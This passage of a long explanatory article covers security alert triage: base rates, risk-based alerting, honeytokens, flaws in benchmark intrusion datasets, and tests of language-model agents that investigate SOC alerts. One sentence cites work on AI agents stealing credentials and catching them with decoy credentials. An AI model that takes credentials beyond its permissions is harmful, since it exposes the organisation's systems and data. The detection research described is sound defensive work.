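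The errors usually aren't independent. A technician moving records to a new server might log in at midnight, open 5,000 files and send a very large transfer, so several detectors would be wrong for the same reason. Waiting for a third sign also takes time. In this example, that sign can't come before the intruder starts moving between machines, and it may come only when the data is already leaving. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes planning the delay through "waiting-time policies", as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

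Combining evidence works in some tests. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) presents ProvFusion, which examines each item of computer activity in several ways and takes a vote. A harmless item that looks odd in one view usually looks ordinary in the others, so it isn't flagged, while attack items tend to look at least moderately suspicious in all of them. ProvFusion therefore caught more of the attack activity and also raised fewer false alarms, and changing the threshold could not have achieved both.

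SOCs can also combine alerts after detectors raise them. The simplest method is to merge repeats, so that a program that sends 10,000 suspicious requests causes one alert. This reduces the work but doesn't necessarily raise precision, because real alerts may merge as well. In Axelsson's example, if each group of ten records becomes one event, there are 2 attack events in 100,000, and b is still 0.00002. Merging can also discard details that investigators need. At the supercomputing centre, the merged alerts often left out which machines an attacker had targeted, and Yang and colleagues had to recover this information from much larger connection logs that the SOC kept for only two years.

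A more ambitious method, risk-based alerting, scores each alert according to what else happened on the same machine at about the same time. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of it in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), using eight sets of alerts from four test networks and one company. Their score rises when many alerts, or many different types of alert, occur close together. It also depends on the alert's severity, how rare its type is and whether it recurs at regular intervals.

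The combined score ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for sorting by severity and 50% for no sorting. In the set with the lowest base rate, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. The top 10% of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, while sorting by severity would have put only about 29 there. About 5% of the alerts in that top tenth of the combined ranking were real, compared with 0.5% of the whole set.

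These are good results for a method that needs no training and can process 413 alerts a second on one thread of a desktop computer. Uetz and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone selling something more expensive, such as a language model, should have to show that it does better. But only the company's data contained the activity of real users, and even there the researchers simulated the attack. The best version also uses alerts from before and after the one it scores, so with a one-hour window it has to wait half an hour. A version that uses only earlier alerts can work immediately, but its average was 0.75. Uetz and colleagues call that drop manageable, although it leaves the method barely ahead of sorting by severity.

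Rarity by itself was no better than chance at picking out the real alerts, and variety was the best single predictor in the test by Uetz and colleagues. Yang and colleagues examined three real attacks and found that each stood out because of a rare combination of alerts on one machine. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the measure Yang and colleagues used adds up a rarity score for each different type of alert on the machine that day, so it also rises with variety. Neither method helps if no detector raises an alert, and the supercomputing centre's network monitoring raised no relevant alert for four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

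Another option is to score accounts or machines instead of single events. Suppose 1,000 accounts produce the million daily records and an intruder controls one of them. The base rate is then 1 in 1,000, which is 50 times higher than before. The detector has to score each account's whole day of activity, with a low F for that score, because flagging every account that has a suspicious record would produce too many false alarms. With 1,000 records per account and F = 0.001 for each record, 63% of harmless accounts would have at least one false alarm every day.

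If it manages D = 0.7 and F = 0.001 per account, its precision that day is about 41%. Over a year, however, a hospital that suffers one ten-day intrusion has ten bad account-days out of 365,000, so b is about 0.00003 and precision is back to roughly 2%. That amounts to about seven real alarms and 365 false ones. One false alarm a day is a manageable amount of work, but 1,000 a day would be too many, even at the same precision.

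Decoys bring F close to zero. A honeytoken is a decoy item, such as a fake password file or access key, that has no legitimate use. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that any interaction with a genuine decoy is therefore an unambiguous violation. Harmless activity can still trigger an alarm, as when a backup program opens every file on a server, but staff can usually identify and exclude such programs.

The weakness of decoys is D, because the intruder has to touch one. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which deals with the theft of credentials by AI agents, gives a formula for this. If there are m real credentials and k decoys, and the thief picks one at random, the chance of detection is

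k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a decoy that the thief has taken. With 20 real credentials, 5 decoys and β = 0.1, the chance is 18%. With 20 decoys it is 45%. A thief who tries several credentials is more likely to pick a decoy, while one who already has the technician's password and needs nothing else may never touch one.

The formula also assumes that the thief can't tell decoys from real credentials. *PHANTOM* points out that a fake key made from a template may have the right format but a generic user name that doesn't fit the organisation. In its tests, programs designed to spot fakes flagged 39.1% of template-based decoys and 13% of decoys tailored to the organisation.

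Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants two million honeytokens, a type of decoy, in use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results from the agency's trials so far, along with a warning that decoys could lead to a false sense of security. The formula supports that warning, because if decoys catch 18% of thieves, an organisation that gets no alerts from them has learned very little about whether a thief is present.

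Some decoys work only after a theft. Honeywords, which Juels and Rivest proposed in 2013, are fake passwords stored next to each user's real one. Someone who steals the password database can't tell which is which, and an attempt to log in with a fake one reveals the theft. Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, note that no major login platform has adopted the idea, partly because convincing fakes are hard to generate and to fit into existing systems. A stolen honeytoken can also raise an alarm when the thief tries to use it, even if every other detector missed the intrusion, but by then the thief has already copied whatever was stored with it.

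## Why accuracy on test data does not carry over to live networks

To measure how often a detector catches attacks, researchers need traffic in which they already know where the attacks are. Organisations rarely publish their traffic because it reveals what people do online. Most studies therefore use a few public datasets recorded on test networks. Each record usually describes one connection between two machines, called a flow, with measurements such as its duration and the number of packets each side sent. The dataset's creators label every flow as harmless or as a type of attack.

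Detectors get very high scores on these datasets. *From Detection to Response* (2026) reports 99.84% accuracy on CIC-IDS2018, a Canadian dataset of simulated attacks. When most traffic is harmless, accuracy can be high even for a poor detector. On CIC-IDS2017, a smaller predecessor, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 80% of the time. But detectors also do well on the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) repeated a common test on CIC-IDS2017 by shuffling the flows, training on 70% and testing on the other 30%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, got an F1 score of 0.997.

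Campos then held out whole attack campaigns, so that no campaign appeared in both the training and test data. F1 fell to between 0.289 and 0.596, depending on the model and its settings. The best model missed 53% of the attack flows.

Campos mainly blames shuffling for the inflated scores, but errors in the original data probably caused much of the drop under the strict test. On a corrected version of the dataset, the same test gave scores between 0.797 and 0.949. The corrected version also leaves out attacks that failed, which may make the test easier.

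### Where the high scores come from

Shuffling raises test accuracy because one attack produces many similar flows. Slowloris, for example, ties up a web server by opening many connections and keeping them open. CIC-IDS2017 originally had 5,791 Slowloris flows. A 70/30 shuffle puts about 4,050 of them in the training data, and the model is tested on the other 1,740, which came from the same tool in the same session. Shuffling also lets the model use flows recorded at 10:30 to classify flows from 10:15. A detector on a live network has neither advantage when a new attack begins.

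Simulated traffic can be far too uniform. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reports serious design problems in all seven of the popular datasets it audited. In CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service attack (an attempt to overwhelm a server) targets the same default web page, so the server's replies totalled within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of the attack flows. No harmless flow had replies of that size. A neural network called LUCID, which reads 100 values per connection, had scored an F1 of 0.997 on these attacks. Flood and colleagues matched that score with a simple model that used three measurements. LUCID may still be better on real traffic, but we can't tell from its results on this dataset.

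Other features reflect how the researchers built the test network. Every internet packet carries a "time to live", a counter that limits how many routers it can pass through. In UNSW-NB15, an Australian dataset, that counter and the type of protocol are enough to separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy, although neither has much to do with how the attacks work. Campos also found that a model trained on CIC-IDS2018 caught a surprisingly large share of cross-site scripting attacks, even though flow records don't include the text of web requests, which is where the malicious content is. Campos suspects that the model had learned the timing or size of the traffic produced by the script that simulated the attacks.

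A model can score well on test data by learning the rule used to label the traffic instead of learning to detect attacks. The creators of the CIDDS-001 dataset labelled all traffic from two common web ports on one server as "unknown" or "suspicious", without knowing whether it was part of an attack. Models scored nearly 100% with those labels. *Machine Learning for Network-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) considers these scores very unlikely to reflect any ability to detect intrusions.

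Attacks are also far more common in the test data than on live networks. They make up about 20% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017, so the random forest that scored 0.997 there had a precision of 99.6%. With the same detection and false positive rates, its precision would be about 2% at the site Axelsson imagined, where 20 records in a million belong to attacks.

### Errors in the standard datasets

For years the standard test dataset was KDD Cup 1999, which Campos describes as synthetic, repetitive and unbalanced. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* recounts that these shortcomings led Tavallaee and colleagues to publish an improved version, NSL-KDD, in 2009. Flood and colleagues left both datasets out of their audit because both derive from an older simulation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, that researchers have long known to be faulty. NSL-KDD cleaned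 up the records, but they still describe unrealistic traffic.

CIC-IDS2017 was meant to be a modern replacement. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the raw traffic and found that 25.9% of the flows were meaningless. The two sides of an internet connection each send a closing message, but the software that built the dataset ended the flow after the first one. It then recorded the leftover packets as a separate flow, with the same label as the original.

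The dataset's creators also labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between the attacker and the victim during a certain period, whether or not anything malicious happened in it. In the botnet attack, infected machines tried to contact their controller and were refused two times out of three. A random forest trained on these flows learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. One denial-of-service tool closed the connections it was supposed to hold open, so its simulated attack was ineffective.

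Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records and tested the random forest again.

| Type of traffic | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Database attack (SQL injection) | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
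| Slow denial of service (Slowhttptest) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Accuracy over the whole dataset was 0.99 both before and after. The rare attacks, which include web attacks an intruder might use to reach a database, make up so little of the data that a model can miss all of them without changing that figure. The dataset also contains only one botnet attack, so the training and test flows both came from it, and the new botnet score of 0.99 is weak evidence that the model would detect a different botnet.

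Liu, Engelen and colleagues later found many more errors in both Canadian datasets and released corrected versions (*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, 2022). One error was a leftover file in the 2018 data that repeats traffic from the previous day. The instructions for the accompanying software, *CNS2022 Code* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022), include a step to delete it.

Even corrected data can be very repetitive. The version by Engelen and colleagues has 159,023 flows from port scans, in which an attacker checks which services a machine offers. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) also starts from a corrected release, but has only 7,695 port-scan flows after removing exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. Most probes in a scan presumably look identical as flow records. If researchers shuffle and split such data without removing the copies, many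 test flows will also be in the training data.

Detectors are also difficult to compare, because researchers prepare the data differently. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared papers that reported how many flows of each type they used from CIC-IDS2017, and found that no two reported the same counts. A detector that scores 0.2 points higher than another may just have had easier data.

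### Training on one network and testing on another

A stricter test is to train a model on one network and use it on another. Campos did this with the two Canadian datasets, which should be a fairly easy case because they share a design and most of their attack tools. A random forest trained on the 2017 data caught 68% of the attack flows in the 2018 data, and 90% of its alarms were correct. XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, caught only 24%, although almost all its alarms were correct. When trained on the 2018 data and used on the 2017 data, the random forest caught 40% of the attack flows, and about half its alarms were correct.

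The random forest's F1 on the 2018 data was 0.776, well below the 0.997 it reached on shuffled 2017 data. But a random forest trained on the 2018 data scored only 0.767 when Campos held out whole attacks. For the random forest, moving to a new network therefore seems to have done little extra harm, since unfamiliar attacks alone were enough to lower the score. XGBoost lost more when the network changed.

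Models generally lose more performance the less a new network resembles the one they were trained on. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) trained models on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. Models trained on labelled attacks lost 56% of their performance on average. Models trained without labels lost 28%, but they had performed worse to begin with. For industrial networks, *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites losses of up to 30 percentage points in the F1 score averaged across traffic types.

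Some of these tests are harder than real use. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that one model caught only 5.41% of attacks on a second network, but the two datasets shared only seven features, which gave the model little information. Results are also sometimes better than expected. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), the detectors missed most attacks from other networks, but one reached an F1 of 0.82 on botnets without any botnet traffic in its training data.

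The hospital could also train a detector on its own traffic, which would avoid part of the problem. That traffic would include plenty of normal behaviour but probably very few attacks. These cross-network results matter most for products that arrive already trained.

### Earlier explanations of the gap

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded. Machine learning is better at recognising things like those it has already seen than at finding something new. A program that reads handwritten digits can train on thousands of examples of each digit, and no new digits will appear. A detector meant to catch new attacks has no examples of them, so it can only learn what is normal and treat everything else as suspicious, although much unfamiliar traffic is harmless.

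They also noted that a bad product recommendation does little harm, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may lead to a stolen database. Normal traffic varies enormously, and an analyst told only that something is unusual doesn't know what happened or whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for machine learning, and recommended giving it narrow tasks and working out why it succeeds or fails.

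Campos's results offer some support for giving models narrow tasks. A model that had to identify every type of attack in CIC-IDS2018 recognised 0.2% of the flows from distributed denial-of-service attacks, which come from many machines at once. A model trained only to find those attacks caught 68.4%, though half its alarms were false.

A decade later, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of them, the data at least partly misrepresented the real problem. In 73%, the model had benefited from information it would not have in use, such as data from the future. More than half relied only on laboratory tests. Only four of the papers were about network intrusion detection.

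Kitsune, a well-known detector made of several neural networks, had been tested on a recording of a botnet infecting household devices. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that raised an alarm whenever the number of packets in ten seconds was outside the normal range. With one false alarm per thousand harmless packets, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the rule caught 99.6%. The infection produced so much traffic that counting packets was enough to detect it, and all harmless traffic seemed to stop when it began. The recording therefore could not show whether Kitsune's complexity was worthwhile. Nor does the result establish that counting packets is a good way to find botnets, as Arp and colleagues point out.

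Arp and colleagues contacted 135 authors whose work they had criticised. Forty-nine replied, and all of them agreed that their paper might have at least one of the problems.

### Whether newer models do better

Network foundation models are a recent attempt to solve this problem. Developers first train a model on large amounts of unlabelled traffic, for example by hiding parts of packets and making it predict them. They then adjust it for a particular task with a smaller labelled dataset. If the first stage teaches the model how networks behave in general, the model should cope better with unfamiliar ones. *Talk Like a Packet* (Mayhoub, Foh and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat others on several tasks and needed few labels, which would help the many organisations that have recorded few attacks.

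*Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) examined what four of these models learn, using five datasets. Each model converts a flow into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Different flows should produce clearly different vectors, but the vectors were very alike, with an average similarity of 0.86 on a scale where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Correcting this raised F1 by up to 0.35 without changing the models' design, so they may have a good deal of room for improvement. The models also relied partly on the contents of packets, which encryption often hides on live networks.

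Models also still rely on giveaway features. In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran 348 experiments, hiding parts of the input from models that classify encrypted traffic. They found that models had memorised values that computers choose more or less at random for each session, which don't help to recognise later sessions. Most of the proposed classifiers had also mistakenly used unencrypted traffic because their developers relied on old datasets. *ProtoTab* (2026) cites reassessments in which removing such clues and properly separating training data from test data cut the accuracy of leading models by more than 20 percentage points.

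These checks can also mislead in the other direction, by making a model seem more dependent on internet addresses than it is. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced every address in the test data with zeros, and two foundation models lost 11 to 13 points. When the researchers also removed the addresses from the training data, the models recovered almost all the loss. The models had used the addresses because they were available, but could learn to do nearly as well without them.

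Much of this work is about distinguishing between applications, such as video calls and file downloads. An intruder using the technician's account may be harder to recognise than either. The foundation models are promising, but these tests on recorded traffic don't show that the models detect intruders better on live networks.

### How detectors go out of date

A detector that works well when the hospital installs it can get worse as activity on the network changes, a shift researchers call concept drift. Suppose the technician normally opens 40 patient files a day and the detector raises an alarm above 80. The hospital then buys a new records system that opens two files for every patient, which raises the technician's average to 80. The detector now raises a false alarm on about half of working days, and these alarms will become rarer only if the detector relearns what is normal.

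Attackers also change their methods, which lowers the detection rate without any visible sign. But some keep using old ones, which is why old signatures were still useful at the SOC that Teuwen and Zambon studied.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model, and some of the clearest measurements of how much retraining is needed come from malware detection. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) compared retraining at every time interval with retraining only when a statistical test found that the data had changed. For one malware family, the second approach needed 35 models, almost 50% fewer than the first. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5% on average, excluding one type of model that did badly throughout. The paper's general estimate is a reduction of about 40%.

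Labelling new examples may cost more than the computing time. If an analyst needs two minutes to judge a flow, labelling 5,000 flows for a monthly update takes 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. At Axelsson's base rate, a random sample of that size would contain an attack only about one month in ten. The hospital would therefore learn much more about normal traffic but almost nothing about new attacks, unless it bought or simulated examples of them.

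Retraining also takes time, and the old model stays in use until the new one is ready. *When to Retrain* (2026) says researchers often ignore this delay. The new model may be worse than the old one, so it needs testing before it is used. Updating a model continuously avoids the wait, but *METANOIA* (2025), which describes a detector for individual computers, warns that simply adding continuous learning to an anomaly detector makes it worse at finding intrusions.

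### What a convincing field test would need

Arp and colleagues recommend deploying a detector on a real network where possible, while accepting that privacy and ethics sometimes prevent it. A convincing test of this kind would have several features that the usual ones lack:

- The developers fix the model and its alarm threshold before the test starts. If the model normally updates itself, they fix the method of updating.
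- The detector runs for months on a working network, so that the test includes software upgrades, staff changes and other ordinary disruptions.
- Testers carry out realistic intrusions that the developers don't know about in advance, including slow thefts through genuine accounts. They keep their own record of what they did, because a detector's alerts can't reveal what it missed.
- The organisation's existing rules and a very simple detector run on the same traffic for comparison.
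- The results include false alarms per day, the number of intrusions caught, and whether each alert came before the data left.

The number of intrusions in a test matters more than the number of flows, because a million flows from one attack still represent only one attack. If a detector catches ten out of ten separate intrusions, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, since a detector with that rate would have about a 5% chance of catching all ten. By the same standard, it would have to catch 59 in a row to show that its rate is at least 95%. Few organisations would pay for 59 realistic break-ins, so several would probably have to share the work.

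Some existing studies meet part of this standard. CISA's red teams attacked working networks and kept their own record of the attacks, but they tested whole organisations, not single detectors. Teuwen and Zambon, and separately Yang and colleagues, analysed real alerts, which include the confusing harmless activity that simulations leave out, but undiscovered intrusions are missing from both studies' counts.

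A buyer can run a smaller version of the test. The hospital could run a new detector on its network for three months without acting on the alerts, hire testers to attempt a few thefts of dummy records, and compare the results with those of its existing tools. Three or four attempts could expose a serious weakness before the hospital depended on the product, though they would be too few to establish a detection rate. Three months of alerts would give a good estimate of how many false alarms the detector produces a day.

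## Sorting real alarms from false ones: analysts and language-model agents

Whichever detector an organisation installs, someone has to triage its alerts. In many SOCs a tier-1 analyst does this first and escalates suspicious alerts to more experienced colleagues in tiers 2 and 3. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a colleague's time, but closing a real one may let an attack go unnoticed, because nobody has much reason to look at a closed alert again.

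### How analysts triage, and why they close real alerts

Suppose the hospital's SOC gets an alert at 11:40 pm that the technician's account has opened 400 patient files. The analyst still has to find out whether the technician is on shift, which machine the login came from, what else the account did that evening, and whether anyone approved a job that would explain it. A note about moving records to a new server would settle the question, but it may be in a maintenance calendar that the SIEM doesn't collect.

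If a security operations center gets 1,000 alerts a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. A team that fills four shifts a day has just under two minutes for each alert, so analysts skim some and skip others. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) links this alert fatigue to overlooked incidents and staff turnover. Turnover probably makes the fatigue worse, since new analysts don't yet know which odd-looking activity is normal for the organization.

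Analysts have complained about this for years. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked SOC staff about their alarms. The study was qualitative, so the 99% isn't a measured rate. Many of the "false positives" staff described were benign triggers, like those Yang and colleagues later counted at the supercomputing centre.

### The Homeland Security intrusion

In May 2026, analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security twice dismissed alarms about a real intrusion into the Homeland Security Information Network, which police forces, government agencies and private companies use to share intelligence and plan event security. The network holds no classified information, but Warner (2026), in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Breach of DHS Information-Sharing Network*, expressed deep concern about the breach. Agencies were relying on the network for the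 football World Cup at the time.

TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* summarises an internal departmental readout, the fullest account of the sequence. The first flag came as early as 15 May. Analysts judged it a false positive, and did the same with a second flag. The department declared a breach on 4 June, 20 days after the first flag. The intruders altered files on servers, ran malicious code through a legitimate web-server program, installed backdoors, stole files of credentials and deleted logs. In mid-July investigators still didn't know whether the intruders had copied any of the network's intelligence.

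The department has publicly confirmed much less. In a statement quoted by the journalist Raphael Satter, it acknowledged a "recent cyber incident" in an "unclassified legacy information sharing environment" but gave no dates. Anonymous sources in the earliest news reports placed the breach between late May and early June. DiMolfetta (2026) later reported in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* that the first detection was in mid-to-late May. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is reviewing the incident, and an official chronology may follow. The office is likely to criticise the department for telling Congress late, according to *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

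The detectors worked, but the department lost the three weeks in triage, so TechRadar's description of them as "undetected access" isn't quite right. TechRadar suggests that recent staff cuts may have weakened the department's defences.

The second dismissal is harder to excuse than the first, because two flags on the same system within three weeks are normally stronger evidence than one. But an analyst who checks a system's history and finds a similar alert marked "false positive" may assume the new one is false too. This is often correct, because misconfigured software sets off the same alarm repeatedly. If an analyst at the department reasoned this way, the first mistake made the second more likely.

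### How a language-model agent investigates an alert

When a language-model agent does the tier-1 analyst's job, the model reads the alert and chooses a query. Ordinary software runs it in the SIEM and returns the matching records as text. The model then chooses another query or judges whether the alert is real.

Eilertsen and colleagues built a simple version out of three separate calls to a model. In their test, the alert contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". A fixed query first produced an overview of the network logs, including the number of alerts and the most common addresses. The first call used this overview to pick from four ready-made queries and choose keywords to search for in the text logs. It could also write one query of its own. The second call summarised the results. The third received only that summary and answered "malicious", "benign", "uncertain" or "requires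 further investigation". If the answer was "requires further investigation", the whole process ran once more.

Splitting the work like this keeps each call short, but the third call can't use a clue that the second left out. The logs ran from 25 minutes before the alert to five minutes after it, so a slow theft might not have shown up in them.

The models were significantly more accurate with this workflow than without it. However, Eilertsen and colleagues ran them many times on only two half-hour stretches of logs from one web server, one during an attack and one outside it. Repeated runs are a good way to check whether a model gives the same answer each time, but two samples provide little evidence of how the models would handle the variety of alerts that a SOC receives.

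### Five methods on the same 1,247 alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test that covers far more alerts. The researchers, from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network into a working SIEM. They took 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 from a simulated attack and 1,022 harmless. An agent received one alert at a time and had to decide what to look up. It could search for other alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an account or address through the records, count alerts, and look for spikes or rare combinations.

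The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. All five used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the same search tools.

| Method | How the agent works | Attack alerts dismissed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates and decides, then reviews its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
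| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Decides, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest method missed the fewest attack alerts. It also used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 5,100 per alert, compared with 33,400 for Chain-of-Verification, which did worst.

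The methods mostly made different mistakes, and only 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past all five. A SOC that ran all five and escalated any alert that at least one of them flagged would have caught the other 199 (88%), but would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts.

### Why the agents dismissed attacks

The researchers read the record of every investigation and found three habits behind the errors.

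The agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was false. When ReAct found no records at all, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. But a search can also return nothing because the agent checked the wrong ten minutes or the wrong account. Across all five methods, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 211 of those (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole set, so these dismissed alerts were about as likely to be attacks as alerts picked at random.

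Empty searches and wrong answers may occur together partly because some attack alerts are harder, but a comparison of two methods suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated nearly the same number, 85 and 79, of the 120 attack alerts where both found records. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often ended up with no records.

Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 answers, correcting 16 and making 79 right ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, it had found no new record and had only reinterpreted the old ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 answers and made 132 right ones wrong. Self-Refine's review raised its false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification's review cut the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67. Self-review seems to be a weak check when it starts from the same notes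 and reasoning as the original answer.

The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, even though nobody else will review a dismissal. With four of the five methods, fewer searches returned results before a dismissal than before an escalation. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches with results before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

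People presumably have all three habits too. Organisation A's analysts, for example, treated missing information about a server as reassurance.

### A redesigned agent

The researchers then built a system called AIDA to avoid these mistakes. A model called the Strategist chooses the searches and commits to a verdict, citing the records that support it. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and notes whether each one found records, found nothing or failed. A second model, the Adversary, looks for contradictions and missing evidence without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. A third, the Judge, makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches.

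The Judge escalates an alert only if there is concrete evidence of an attack. It dismisses one only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation, or if the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

One of the alerts concerned an employee's successful email login. The Strategist flagged seven logins to the account in three minutes as too fast for a person and suggested, with 95% confidence, that this was an attack. The Adversary objected that all seven came from one internal address with no failed attempts, as happens when an email program keeps reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

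On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA dismissed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, so analysts would have received 18.4% of all alerts. AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and it always found at least one record before deciding on an attack alert. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. At the supercomputing centre, which received at least 24,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost nearly a million dollars a year unless the SOC merged or filtered the alerts first.

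Better searching, rather than the argument between the models, probably accounts for most of the extra attacks caught. The Judge probably accounts for the drop in false alarms from 43 to 12. The researchers also tested parts of the system on a smaller set of 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The Strategist alone caught 50 attack alerts and raised five false alarms. The full system also caught 50 and raised one false alarm, but it used more than five times as many tokens. With so few alerts, the difference could be chance, but it fits the larger test, in which the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, removing a false alarm each time.

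### How far the result carries

There is good reason to doubt that AIDA would miss only 3.1% of real alerts in a live SOC, because the attack in the test was mostly web scanning. Of the 225 alerts, 126 came from a program guessing the addresses of hidden pages and 94 from a search for flaws in WordPress, a common website system. Three came from a scan of the services that machines offer, and two from privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains greater powers on a machine. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 web-scanning alerts but only one of the other five.

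The alerts were also unusually easy to separate. Two detection rules, both for failed web requests, produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could escalate every alert from those two rules, dismiss the rest, and miss only five attack alerts with no false alarms. The agents weren't given this shortcut, and it would be useless on another network. But because it beats AIDA's result without any investigation, the test can't show that an agent is good at difficult investigations. The researchers also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, which may have helped it with this attack in particular.

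A high miss rate for alerts matters less when one attack causes dozens of them. Although Direct-Prompt dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, it still escalated 86 from the page-guessing and 47 from the WordPress scan, and an analyst needs only one to start looking. But the stages that matter most for a data theft may cause only one or two alerts each, so a single wrong dismissal could cause the analyst to miss a stage.

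A second test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* partly answers these objections. AIDA, with its instructions unchanged, was run on 337 alerts from a recording of a different simulated attack, which included password cracking and data exfiltration. It caught 19 of the 20 alerts (about 6% of the total) that came from the attack, and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 75%, and both attacks come from the same family of recordings.

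The share of real attacks matters even more. In the main test 18% of the alerts came from an attack, whereas at the supercomputing centre only about 0.01% related to a successful one. Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 alerts, of which ten are real, or one in 1,000. The table applies the precision formula to the two agents, assuming they make errors at the same rates as in the main test. (Direct-Prompt's published scores work out at a single false alarm among the 1,022 harmless alerts.)

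| Result for 10,000 alerts, ten of them real | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated | 6 | 9.7 |
| Real alerts dismissed | 4 | 0.3 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 10 | 117 |
| Share of escalations that are real | 38% | 8% |

AIDA's precision would fall from 95% to 8%, so fewer than one in ten of its escalations would be genuine. Direct-Prompt would have a much higher F1 score than AIDA, although AIDA is far ahead in the published comparison. Direct-Prompt's 38% precision is very uncertain because it rests on one false alarm. One false alarm in 1,022 is also consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of half a percent, which would lower its precision to about 10%.

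AIDA would probably still be the better choice for the hospital. Analysts would have 127 alerts to check instead of 10,000, which at ten minutes each is about 21 hours of work, or less than three shifts. The hospital would miss about one real alert in 30, instead of four in ten. The Judge is also worth using here, because without it the same 10,000 alerts would produce about 420 false alarms, too many for a team that covers four shifts.

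All of this assumes that harmless alerts in a live SOC are as easy to recognise as those in the test, where 96% were email logins, generic network alerts or the start of ordinary encrypted connections. A contractor's security test or an administrator's unusual script would be harder to recognise as harmless. The agents also had no access to maintenance records, staff roles or the purpose of each server. The researchers suggest giving them tools to search such records, which might help as much as a better model.

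### Newer models and other benchmarks

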